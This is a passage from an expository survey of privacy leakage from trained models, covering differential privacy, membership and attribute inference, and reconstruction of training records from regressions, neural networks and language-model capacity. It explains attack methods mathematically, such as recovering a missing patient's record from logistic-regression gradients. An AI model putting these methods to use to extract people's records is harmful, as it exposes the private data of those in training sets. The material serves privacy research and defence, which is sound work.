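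Whether a release leaks information about a person depends on what we compare. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the traditional comparison, which is between what someone could infer about the person before and after the release. By that test, the discovery that smoking causes cancer violates every smoker's privacy. Differential privacy instead compares a release made with the person's record to one made without it.

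The two tests can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 smokers in the study get lung cancer, or 15%, and the insurer had assumed 1%. If Mary is one of the 300 and withdraws her record, the study finds 299 cases among 1,999 smokers, or 14.96%. The insurer's estimate of her risk still rises by almost 14 percentage points, and including her record would add only 0.04 of a point.

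The same disagreement came up over the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina using their names, addresses and census data. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older kind, which they took as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that calling this a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that these predictions are not about the individual, since they change when a person moves house or takes a new name.

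Han and Wang (2015), in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that inferring one person's data from other people's records can disclose private information if the inference is accurate enough. They note that differential privacy simply assumes such inferences don't count as disclosures. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, discuss a similar concern under the name of group privacy. Patients who share data about a rare condition may make it possible to detect that condition in other people, who never consented. Models can also infer information about someone's health from seemingly harmless data, such as the way they walk.

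These critics are right that such predictions can hurt people. In Dwork's own example, Mary pays more for insurance. To prevent this, the hospital would have to limit what the model predicts or who may use it, because guarding its patients' records better wouldn't help. The harm is also no evidence for line 3 of the argument, that the model reveals its training data.

Relatives are a harder case. If Mary withdraws her genome from a study but her sister stays in, the study still contains much of Mary's genetic information, so comparing it with and without Mary's record understates what it reveals about her. Differential privacy protects groups, but the protection weakens as the group grows. For $c$ people, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{c\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it rises from 1.11 for one person to 1.65 for a family of five. Dwork and Naor expect the protection to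 disappear for large groups, because the release is meant to provide information about them.

A model may also reveal facts about its training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks on models, calls this property inference and proves that differential privacy doesn't in general prevent it. Such facts don't identify any patient, though the hospital might have its own reasons to keep them confidential.

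### Membership and attributes

Salem and colleagues describe membership inference as a game. Someone flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The attacker sees the record and the model, then guesses whether the record came from the training data. Guessing at random is right half the time, so they measure success by the advantage $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct guess. An attacker who is right 52% of the time has an advantage of 4%.

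As with the cancer-treatment model, membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the dataset has the same disease. So the same successful attack can be membership inference or attribute inference, depending on what the attacker already knows about the dataset. The attacker may also already know that a person is in the dataset. Dwork and Roth imagine an urgent care centre that releases one day's records without names. Someone who saw a neighbour go in that day can narrow the neighbour's condition to the few diagnoses in the records, even if they can't tell which record is the neighbour's.

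Population inference is easy to mistake for the leak of an attribute. Veale and colleagues describe attacks on models that recommend doses of a common anticoagulant whose effects depend strongly on a patient's genes. Using such a model and some demographic information, researchers could infer patients' genetic markers. But any good dosing model has to reflect the link between genes and dose, so the same inference could also work on patients outside the training data. Veale and colleagues mention in a footnote that some critics see no privacy breach here. To settle the matter, one would check whether the attack is more accurate for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

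An attribute inference attack that is more accurate for people in the training data than for other people also reveals membership. An attacker who already knows someone's genetic marker can run the attack on them and check whether it gets the right answer, which will happen more often for people in the training data. Salem and colleagues restate a theorem that any attribute attack with a given advantage over its accuracy on people outside the training data yields a membership attack with the same advantage. A model that resists membership inference on average therefore resists attribute inference too.

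Salem and colleagues show that a model that resists membership inference doesn't necessarily resist reconstruction. In their version of membership inference, the target is an average record, whereas their reconstruction attacker already knows every record except the target. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide to which protections imply which.

### When a reconstruction is convincing

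A recovered record can be correct by luck. If half the patients have some condition, an outsider who guesses whether Mr X has it will be right half the time. An outsider who guesses ten such independent facts will get them all right about once in 1,024 attempts.

Picking out a single person is often easier than it sounds. Suppose an outsider makes up a description that fits one person in 10,000, without looking at any data. In a random dataset of $n$ people, a description that fits a share $w$ of the population fits exactly one person with probability

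$$nw(1 - w)^{n-1}.$$

For 10,000 patients, this comes to about 37%, so an attack that singles someone out a third of the time is not by itself evidence of a leak. An attack's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline, as the census reconstruction's did.

*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose each image in a training set is either the Mona Lisa or a photo of a random citizen, with equal probability. Someone who "recovers" the Mona Lisa hasn't learned anything from the model. An earlier definition dealt with this by comparing every attack with the best fixed guess. In this example, that guess is the Mona Lisa, which is almost always correct, so no attack can do noticeably better, and even one that recovers a citizen's private photo would not count as a leak.

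One could instead require the recovered item to be unlikely to appear in a fresh dataset, but this means choosing a threshold for "unlikely". If the dataset is a list of random bits and the attacker has to guess the value of one of them, every guess has a 50% chance of matching a fresh dataset. A threshold below 50% would therefore exclude every attack on the bits, however reliable, but one above 50% can count trivial guesses as leaks in other settings.

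Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make each attack its own baseline. Draw two datasets, $S$ and $T$, independently from the same population, and train the model on $S$ only. The attacker sees the model and produces a guess $z$, which we then compare with both datasets. The training method is resistant to reconstruction if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[z \text{ matches } S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta.$$

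An attacker who always answers with the Mona Lisa matches both datasets equally often, which is not evidence of a leak. An attacker who produces a citizen's photo matches $S$ but almost never $T$, and this violates the inequality if it happens often enough.

This test needs a known population and training method, but people who attack a real model often have only the finished model. They need to show that a particular text or image is stored in it. A program that takes in the model and outputs the text doesn't prove this, because the program could contain the text itself and ignore the model. Requiring the program to be shorter than the text doesn't solve the problem, because a very short program can print "34" a thousand times without using the model.

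Cohen and colleagues therefore compare the length of the attack program, $|A|$, with the length $K$ of the shortest program that could produce the text without the model. They measure the quality of an extraction by

$$1 - \frac{|A|}{K}.$$

Suppose a doctor's note can't be compressed below 4,000 bits, and a 400-bit program gets the model to output it. The quality is 0.9, and at least 3,600 bits of the note must have come from the model.

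Even a high-quality extraction may not matter. A chatbot that recites the Bible passes the test easily, but the Bible is probably in many of its training documents and is not secret. Cohen and colleagues suggest counting only material that appears at most a few times in the training data.

Nobody can be sure of $K$. Researchers estimate it with ordinary compression software, which can miss patterns. A string that looks random may come from a short formula. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient test can always detect this. This seems fairly unlikely to be a problem for a doctor's note or a photo of a stranger.

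It also matters how the attacker found the program. In one attack that Cohen and colleagues discuss, researchers got an image generator to reproduce training images by prompting it with their captions. A caption contains far less information than an image, so the images must have been stored in the model in some form. But the researchers took the captions from the training data, so the attack doesn't show that someone without that data could have extracted the same images.

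Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction has a single correct definition. They have one condition that guarantees safety and another that identifies a successful attack, and some systems meet neither. Failing to satisfy differential privacy doesn't mean that an attack exists, either. A hospital that publishes one count without adding noise fails the definition, but in most cases nobody could use that count to learn about a patient. So a model without a privacy guarantee may leak in one of the stronger senses, but someone still has to demonstrate an attack to show that it does.

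### Exposing a few people completely

A release can be disastrous for a few people even when it is perfectly safe for most. Dwork and Roth give the example of publishing a few randomly chosen rows of the dataset in full.

Suppose the hospital publishes the complete records of 400 of its 10,000 patients and destroys the rest. Anyone can then estimate the share of patients with a given condition, usually to within 5 percentage points, or train a rough diagnostic model. Although 400 people have had their entire medical records published, this isn't a leak by the 90% standard of the reconstruction theorems, because the other 96% of patients had no records published. Average membership inference barely registers it either, because an attacker who says "in" only for the published records is right just 52% of the time in the coin-flip game.

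Differential privacy does account for it, through $\delta$. Each patient has a 4% chance of being in the published sample, so this release satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.04$. If the hospital published just one random patient's record, $\delta$ would be 0.0001. Even this value allows the complete exposure of one person, so $\delta$ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

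Dwork and Roth regard whether to sacrifice the privacy of "just a few" as a social judgement about harms and benefits, but they warn that the few may be unusual people who need privacy most. Random sampling at least spreads the risk evenly, which a trained model need not do. Veale and colleagues point out that support vector machines, an older type of classifier, can contain some of their training records. These records fix the boundary between the two classes, so a hospital that released such a model would be publishing the data of its borderline cases.

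"Any useful model must leak" could therefore mean that the model must expose at least one person or that it must expose nearly everyone. Evidence for the weaker claim is not evidence for the stronger one.

### The test in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes records with the names replaced by codes, since someone with the key can reverse the process. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model is in a similar position if an attacker can combine it with other data to recover training records. Patients might then have rights over the model itself, such as the right to have their data erased from it, although Veale and colleagues knew of no such attacks outside research at the time. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which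 brings together the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone, using all the means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model or obtain such data by querying it. Because the likelihood need not be zero, a model can pass this test while still depending on its training data.

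## Is a trained model a set of accurate answers about its data?

Line 2 of the argument is that a useful model amounts to many accurate answers about its training data. For logistic regression, this is literally true. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, showed that anyone who has the fitted coefficients and already knows the patients' non-secret attributes can work out exact counts about the training data. With enough such models, they can use the counts to recover nearly all the patients' secret bits, just as they could with published statistics.

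### The counts inside a regression

Let $s_i$ again be patient $i$'s secret bit, here for having the disease, and let $u_i$ be a list of the patient's known attributes, such as 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. Everyone's list starts with a 1, so that the model can include a baseline risk. With coefficients $\theta$, the model estimates the patient's risk as

$$p_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot u_i}}.$$

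The usual loss is $-\log p_i$ for a patient with the disease and $-\log(1 - p_i)$ for a patient without it. The gradient of this loss, which lists its slope with respect to each coefficient, simplifies to $(p_i - s_i)\,u_i$. At the coefficients $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss, the gradients of all the patients add up to zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i u_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\hat\theta)\, u_i.$$

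Each coefficient gives one equation. The attacker can compute everything on the right side, and the only unknowns on the left are the secret bits. In the equation for smoking, the left side is the number of smokers with the disease, and the right side is the sum of the model's risk estimates for those smokers and the smokers without it. If the training data include 2,000 smokers and their estimates average 15%, exactly 300 of them have the disease.

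A model with 20 attributes and a baseline reveals 21 such counts. Each count carries at most 13.3 bits, so together they provide at most about 280 bits of information on 10,000 secrets. One ordinary regression therefore can't expose most of the patients.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues therefore assume that the hospital releases many models. In their theorem, there are at least twice as many attributes as patients, and the hospital fits a separate regression to each attribute. With 10,000 patients, that means at least 20,000 regressions. If the attributes are random and independent, the attacker recovers all but a vanishing share of the bits. Noise in the coefficients doesn't prevent this unless it reaches roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 in this case. An error of that size in a coefficient can shift the matching count by up to $\sqrt{n}$ people, and errors had to grow at the same rate to defeat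 the Hadamard attack.

Few hospitals would release 20,000 regressions about one disease, though genetic studies often do something similar by testing several hundred thousand variants one at a time. But neighbouring variants are not independent, and the attacker would need to already have every participant's genome.

The method applies well beyond logistic regression. Since $s_i$ is either 0 or 1, any function of it can be written as a straight line, $g(s_i) = g(0) + s_i\,(g(1) - g(0))$. The condition that the gradients add up to zero is therefore linear in the secret bits for any smooth loss function. A classifier's error rate on its training data also gives a linear equation, because it is a sum over the patients. If the hospital published the error rate of the same simple rule for every pair of attributes, the attacker would need far fewer attributes, since a few hundred attributes form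 tens of thousands of pairs.

A model with more coefficients than patients can usually fit every training diagnosis perfectly. If it does, an attacker can enter a patient's attributes and read off the diagnosis without solving any equations. The attacker must already have the patient's other data and know that the patient was in the training set. Recovering the X-rays themselves is harder.

### Recovering images from a network's weights

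Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from the parameters of image classifiers. Their attack relies on an earlier theorem about what happens when training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly. The theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In such a network the parameters keep growing, but their proportions settle down. Up to an overall scale, they approach a solution of

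$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 y_2 g_2 + \dots + \lambda_n y_n g_n.$$

Here, the label $y_i$ of image $x_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $g_i$ lists how sensitive the network's output for that image is to each parameter. $\lambda_i$ is never negative and is zero except for the images closest to the boundary between the two classes. So the trained parameters are a weighted sum with one term for each of these images.

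The attacker starts with candidate images of random noise, at least twice as many as there were training images, then adjusts them and their weights $\lambda$ until the sum matches the network's real parameters. Each parameter provides one equation, and each pixel value of each image is an unknown.

Haim and colleagues attacked one network trained to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, and another trained to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numbers. Each network was trained on only 500 images, for a million passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million parameters, compared with 1.5 million unknown pixel values in its training images. Haim and colleagues show 45 reconstructions from each network beside the most similar training images. Both networks classified all their training images correctly,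 but only 77.6% of new photos and 88.0% of new digits.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and to other loss functions. It measures success by finding the candidate most similar to each training image. An attacker without those images can't make this comparison, so may not know which candidates are real. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that the equations also hold in practice for types of network the theorem doesn't cover, though it uses them to infer whether an example was in the training data.

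The hospital's model has far fewer parameters relative to its data than these networks do. If the hospital shrinks each of its 10,000 X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker has to find about 500 million values. A network with 1.5 million parameters, like those of Knolle and colleagues, provides only one equation for every 334 unknowns. The attack could still work against a small clinic that trains a big network on a few hundred scans, but even then it could recover only the borderline cases.

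### When the equations have one solution

More equations than unknowns don't guarantee that an attacker can find the training data. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, give a simple counterexample. In a two-layer network whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, the equations involve the training images only through

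$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

which is a single weighted sum the size of one image. The network can have millions of parameters, but they all depend on the same sum, and many different sets of images would produce it. If each neuron squares its input, the equations determine only sums of products of pixel values, which still isn't enough to separate the images.

If the neurons cube their input and the network is wide enough, the borderline images become recoverable. For images with $d$ pixel values, the proof requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons, which is about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photos. The networks Shen and colleagues attacked had 1,000 neurons per layer, were of a different type, and had trained on 100 to 500 images. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why attacks on such networks succeed.

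Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, study networks in which only the last layer is trained and the rest stays random. They prove that if such a network is wide enough, an attacker can, with high probability, approximately recover every training record, including those far from the boundary. The proof assumes that training reached the exact optimum, and that the attacker knows the starting weights and solves the equations perfectly. The required width grows with at least the fourth power of the number of records, which is a factor of 100 million for just 100 records. Reconstruction in practice may need much less width, and in their experiments with 100 records it improved steadily as the network got wider. The required width is also lower for data with a simple structure, such as images that are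 all mixtures of a few basic patterns.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, reach the opposite conclusion about the attack by Haim and colleagues. They prove that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many training sets fit the same parameters. Their proof splits one training image into two. For example, if a pixel is 0.5 in the real image, the attacker could replace that image with two others, one with the pixel at 0.3 and one with it at 0.7, each with half the original weight. If both new images activate the same neurons as the original, their contributions add up to the same total, so the equations still hold.

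For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues show that the new images can be arbitrarily far from the real one if the training images don't span the whole space of possible images. A set of 500 photos with 3,072 values each cannot span it. Muralidhar objected to the census reconstruction that a practically infinite number of solutions fit, and this objection is therefore correct for this attack in its pure form.

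However, attackers usually know something about the data. Haim and colleagues used the fact that pixel values have a limited range, which rules out the most distant splits. Shen and colleagues and Tansley and colleagues assume that all the images, treated as points, are the same distance from the origin. This rules out splitting altogether, because the average of two different points at that distance is always closer to the origin. In experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10, Refael and colleagues found that the attack worked less well as they gave the attacker less prior knowledge.

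This shouldn't reassure a hospital much, because everyone knows roughly what an X-ray looks like. But Refael and colleagues also found that networks trained for longer, which satisfy the equations more closely, were harder to attack. One would expect the opposite, because the attack relies on those equations.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave the attacker far more information. Their attacker has the model, the training method and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record.

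For logistic regression, the attacker can easily recover the missing patient's record. The gradients $(p_i - s_i)\,u_i$ of all 10,000 patients add up to zero, and the attacker can compute 9,999 of them, so the missing patient's gradient is minus the sum of the others. This gradient equals the patient's list of attributes multiplied by an unknown number. Since the list starts with a 1, the first entry of the gradient is that number. Dividing by it gives all the patient's attributes, and the secret bit follows. The same kind of subtraction exposed Mr X, whose secret was the difference between two counts. Balle and colleagues stress that the attack works whether or not the model overfits.

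Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to recover the unknown image. They took thousands of images that the attacker might own, added each one in turn to the known records, and trained a copy of the target model each time. The second network learned from these examples to predict the added image from the copy's weights. They then applied it to models trained with an image it had never seen.

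The target models were small. The MNIST model had about 8,000 parameters and 10,000 known training images, and the CIFAR-10 model had about 55,000 parameters and 5,000 known images. The table gives the average squared error per pixel over 1,000 missing images. Balle and colleagues count an attack as successful if its error is lower than that of the closest image the attacker already had.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
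|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack with the standard settings | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Model uses ReLU, a very common type of neuron | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

These are averages, so we can't tell from them what share of the images the attacker recovered. Still, the attack clearly works under the standard settings, and it works almost as well on MNIST when the attacker sees only the model's outputs on 200 images. Overfitting can't explain this, since the models did nearly as well on new images as on their training images. Hiding the image among 50,000 known photos instead of 5,000 didn't protect it, as the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0039.

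The attack fails completely if the attacker doesn't know the random weights from which training started. Balle and colleagues trained 5 million copies with different starting weights, and the results did not improve. Many models would therefore be protected if a company trained them from scratch and kept the details secret. But developers often adapt a public model to their own data, and then the starting weights are public.

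Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic, and someone who wants one patient's X-ray is unlikely to have the other 9,999. They chose this attacker because a defence that works against it will also work against weaker ones. The CIFAR-10 models were also poor, with an accuracy of about 40%. So the experiment is good evidence that a model's parameters can depend on one record in enough detail to reveal it, but weak evidence that an outsider could exploit this.

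### How much a model can hold

A file of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different forms, so nobody can use it to tell apart more than $2^B$ datasets. The bound $nH - K$ on the uncertainty that remains after a model's release rests on the same fact. To apply the bound to a language model, we need to know how many bits the model can hold about its training data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore held 11 bits, and each sequence 704. A model that has stored part of a sequence assigns it a higher probability, so the sequence takes fewer bits to encode using the model. The total number of bits saved across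 all the sequences is the amount the model has memorised.

As Morris and colleagues added more sequences to the training data, the total information stored in the model rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their capacity table, with 6.86 million parameters, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space went unused.

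Other estimates differ, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, falling to 0.7 when the parameters are compressed to 4 bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a test similar to that of Morris and colleagues on another family of models and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

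Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits},$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. This is about one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. Morris and colleagues put the training data at around 7 terabytes, so the model could hold about 0.05% of it.

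The measured capacity is a lower bound, because a better training method might store more, but the file size limits how much the model can store. At 32 bits per parameter, the file is 32 gigabytes, less than 0.5% of the size of the training data, so no attack can recover the whole training set from this model.

But like $nH - K$, this limit doesn't protect any particular record. A doctor's note that can't be compressed below 4,000 bits takes up a tiny part of the capacity, and 28.8 billion bits are enough for 7.2 million such notes. For independent records $X_1, \dots, X_n$ drawn from a known population, Morris and colleagues state the limit in a form equivalent to

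$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i; M) \le B,$$

where $I(X_i; M)$ is the number of bits that the model $M$ reveals about record $i$. Only the sum has a limit, so a few records may account for all of it.

The bound is even less useful when each patient's secret is a single bit, as in the reconstruction theorems. The hospital's network has 1.5 million parameters, which take up 48 million bits at 32 bits each. That is 4,800 times what it would need to store all 10,000 diagnoses. But if each X-ray takes 100,000 bits after compression, the network could store at most 480 of the X-rays.

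The sum also leaves out what an attacker can infer by combining the model with other records. The total weight of 10,000 patients is a single number, but anyone who knows any 9,999 of the weights can use it to work out the last one. Similarly, Balle and colleagues used their knowledge of 50,000 training photos to recover one more from a model far too small to store them all. A small model can therefore expose any person in its training data to an attacker who knows everyone else's records, even if it is useless to an outsider who knows nothing about the data.

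### Unlimited questions to one model

A public prediction service computes every answer from the same fixed model. Anyone with the model file could compute the same answers, so even an infinite list of predictions reveals no more than the $B$ bits in the file. The number of predictions alone therefore doesn't show that the service meets the law's condition of "too many" answers. In the attacks on published statistics, by contrast, the data holder computes each new count from the confidential records, so each count can add information.

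This also limits how accurate a small model can be about its training data. By Dinur and Nissim's first theorem, anyone who could use a model to estimate the count for every possible subset of a 10,000-patient database to within 250 people could recover at least 90% of the secret bits. For this to work on every possible list of secret bits, the model must contain at least about 5,300 bits. A logistic regression with 21 coefficients of 32 bits each has only 672. So for some groups of patients, the attacker's estimate must be off by more than 250 people, even though the 21 counts for the model's own attributes are exact. A small model therefore gives accurate answers to too few questions to support line 2.

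An attacker can still extract most of what a model does contain by querying it, as Balle and colleagues did on MNIST. This matters most when the model is large compared with its data. Kernel methods, for example, predict by comparing each new case with the training records, so the records are in effect part of the model and $B$ grows with the dataset. According to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025), an attacker can rebuild the training data of such models just by querying them.

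The limit of $B$ bits also applies to only one version of the model. A hospital that retrains its model every month and releases each version gives outsiders up to $B$ more bits each time. An attacker can compare two versions to learn about the patients who joined or left the dataset in between.

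## Generalisation: accuracy about the population is not accuracy about the sample

The main objection to line 2 of the argument is that a model might be very accurate about the population, which is what makes it useful, while being too inaccurate about its training data for the reconstruction theorems to apply.

### How much blurring costs

Suppose a share $p$ of the population has some condition. The number of people with it in a random sample of $n$ varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of

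$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

For 10,000 patients and a condition that half the population has, this is 50 people. So even if the hospital publishes an exact count, anyone who uses it to estimate the share in the population should expect to be off by about 50 in 10,000.

The Hadamard attack's guarantee requires errors below about 8 people. The hospital can blur its counts well past that point at little cost. If it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 people, the total error about the population is

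$$\sqrt{50^2 + 20^2} \approx 54,$$

compared with 50 for the exact count. The hospital would lose about as much accuracy by leaving 1,400 patients out of the study.

The same applies to the counts inside a regression. The model that revealed exactly 300 cases among 2,000 smokers was exact only about those smokers. Another sample of 2,000 would typically differ by about 16 cases, so a model that implied 310 would describe smokers in general nearly as well.

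Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the data holder already knows the true population shares and publishes those instead of the sample's. The published figures would typically differ from the sample's counts by about 50 people, and they would reveal nothing about the sample because they don't depend on it. A model that had learned the population perfectly would also be inexact about the sample and reveal nothing about it. No hospital can build such a model, since it has to learn about the population from its sample, but a useful model doesn't have to be exact about its training data.

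Blurring increases the error proportionally more when the condition is rare. If 1% of the population has it, the sampling error is only about 10 people, so adding noise of 20 makes the total error more than twice as large.

### Many counts need more noise

When errors are larger than 8 people, one attack is no longer guaranteed to work, but the attack on Diffix showed that this doesn't prove the data are safe.

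To be safe from every attack, the noise has to grow with the number of answers. Dwork and colleagues calculate how much is enough for noise from the normal distribution. They consider an attacker who knows the whole dataset except which of two versions of one person's record is in it, such as one with the sickle cell trait and one without. If the hospital publishes $k$ counts, each with noise of standard deviation $E$ people, the attacker's chances depend on

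$$\rho = \frac{k}{2E^2}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.01, no attacker can guarantee being right more than 53% of the time whichever version is real. The table shows the noise needed to meet that standard with 10,000 patients, and the resulting error in estimating how common a condition is when half the population has it.

| Counts published | Noise in each count (people) | Total error about the population (people) |
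|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 224 | 229 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Protecting fifty counts takes fairly little noise. But for 20,000, the number in the Hadamard attack, the noise is a tenth of the database. The hospital could accept a weaker privacy standard, and with noise of 100 people the attacker would be right at most 76% of the time. So the gap between sample and population allows a moderate number of useful, private answers, but a hospital that wants to publish thousands must give up a good deal of accuracy or privacy.

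### The gap between training and test loss

If the danger comes from being too accurate about the sample, a model that does just as well on new patients may be safe. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) studied this possibility with a very simple membership attack.

Suppose the model's loss on any record is between 0 and some maximum $B$. The attacker has a patient's record, including the true diagnosis, and uses the model's prediction to compute the loss $\ell$. The attacker then answers "not in the training data" with probability $\ell / B$, and "in" otherwise. For someone outside the training data, the average probability of the first answer is the model's average loss on the population divided by $B$. For someone in the training data, it is the average training loss divided by $B$. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

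$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{training}}}{B}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, then $B = 1$ and the attacker says "in" whenever the model is right. Suppose the model diagnoses 95% of its training patients correctly and 90% of new ones. The advantage is then 5%, so the attacker wins the coin-flip game 52.5% of the time. The advantage is 22.4% for the CIFAR-10 network that Haim and colleagues attacked, which had a much larger gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data.

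Yeom and colleagues tried a related attack that labelled an image as a member of the training set when an image classifier's loss on it was below the average training loss. The attack labelled nearly all the training images as members. On MNIST, where the gap between training and test accuracy was small, only 50.5% of the images it labelled as members were in the training set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes on which the models overfitted badly, the figure was 87.4%.

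A large gap is therefore enough for a leak, but a gap of zero only means that this attack fails. Suppose a model's loss is always exactly 0.10 on training patients, and on new patients it is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The average loss is the same for both groups, but an attacker who checks for a loss of exactly 0.10 can always tell which patients were in the training data.

The gap is also an average over all patients, and some may have a much larger gap than others. Suppose the hospital fits an ordinary linear regression with a separate coefficient for each drug, and only one patient takes a certain rare drug. The regression will set that drug's coefficient to fit her outcome exactly, although a model trained without her might have predicted it badly. Among 10,000 patients, her gap barely changes the average. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without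 Retraining* (2026) derives each record's expected gap for linear regression. The gap is largest for people with unusual attributes who are also hard to predict, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of records $n$ grows.

Better generalisation does help most patients. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained image classifiers on 30,000 CIFAR images and set their attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of images outside the training set. With plain training, the attack identified 19.6% of the training images. When they varied the images during training by cropping, mirroring and other changes, test accuracy rose from 77% to 89%, and the attack identified only 0.18% of the training images, hardly better than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

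But the gap didn't fully determine the risk. Mirroring alone gave a slightly larger gap than plain training, yet the attack found only 4.5% of the images. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) likewise finds that the gap is an imperfect guide to how vulnerable a model is.

### Exposed individuals in models that generalise

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked models whose accuracy on training and test data differed by less than one percentage point, and looked for individuals whose membership in the training data an attacker could still infer.

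Their attacker targets only unusual records. The attacker trains a set of reference models on other data from the same population and looks for records that these models treat as unlike almost anything else. For each target, the attacker compares the real model's loss on it with the losses of reference models trained without it. If the real model's loss is lower than nearly all of those losses, the attacker concludes that the target was in the training data.

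Long and colleagues trained 100 models for each dataset and included each target in half of them. The table gives the results when the attacker answered "in" only if the model's loss on the target was so low that it had at most a 1% chance of arising without the target in the training data. Precision is the share of "in" answers that were right, and recall is the share of cases with the target in the training data that the attacker detected.

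| Dataset | Targets chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 93.4% | 73.9% |
| Census records (Adult) | 13 of 20,000 | 73.9% | 5.2% |
| Breast-cancer samples | 5 of 200 | 88.9% | 3.2% |

The digits clearly show that generalisation doesn't protect everyone. The attack had an advantage of about 69% on the 16 chosen images. Averaged over all 20,000, that is only about 0.05%, which an average-case test would almost certainly miss. More than 16 images may be vulnerable, since Long and colleagues don't claim to have found every vulnerable record. The evidence from records about people is much weaker, because the cancer result rests on nine "in" answers, eight of them right.

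Training the digit models for longer raised their test accuracy from 96% to 98%. The gap between training and test accuracy stayed at about one percentage point, but the attack's recall rose from 6% to 74%, though the targets differed. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters to discourage overfitting, gave more protection. With a looser rule for choosing targets, it cut the number of targets from 52 to 1. The attack still detected that one image in 55% of the models trained on it, with no false alarms.

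The hospital could also refuse to answer questions about its own training patients, but this may not be enough. For one person in the census data, the direct attack never succeeded at the 1% level. The attacker then queried 15 artificial records whose predictions tended to change when that person was in the training data, combined the answers, and detected the person in 14% of the models that included them, again with no false alarms. This is only seven models, but it means that one person's record can detectably change predictions for other records.

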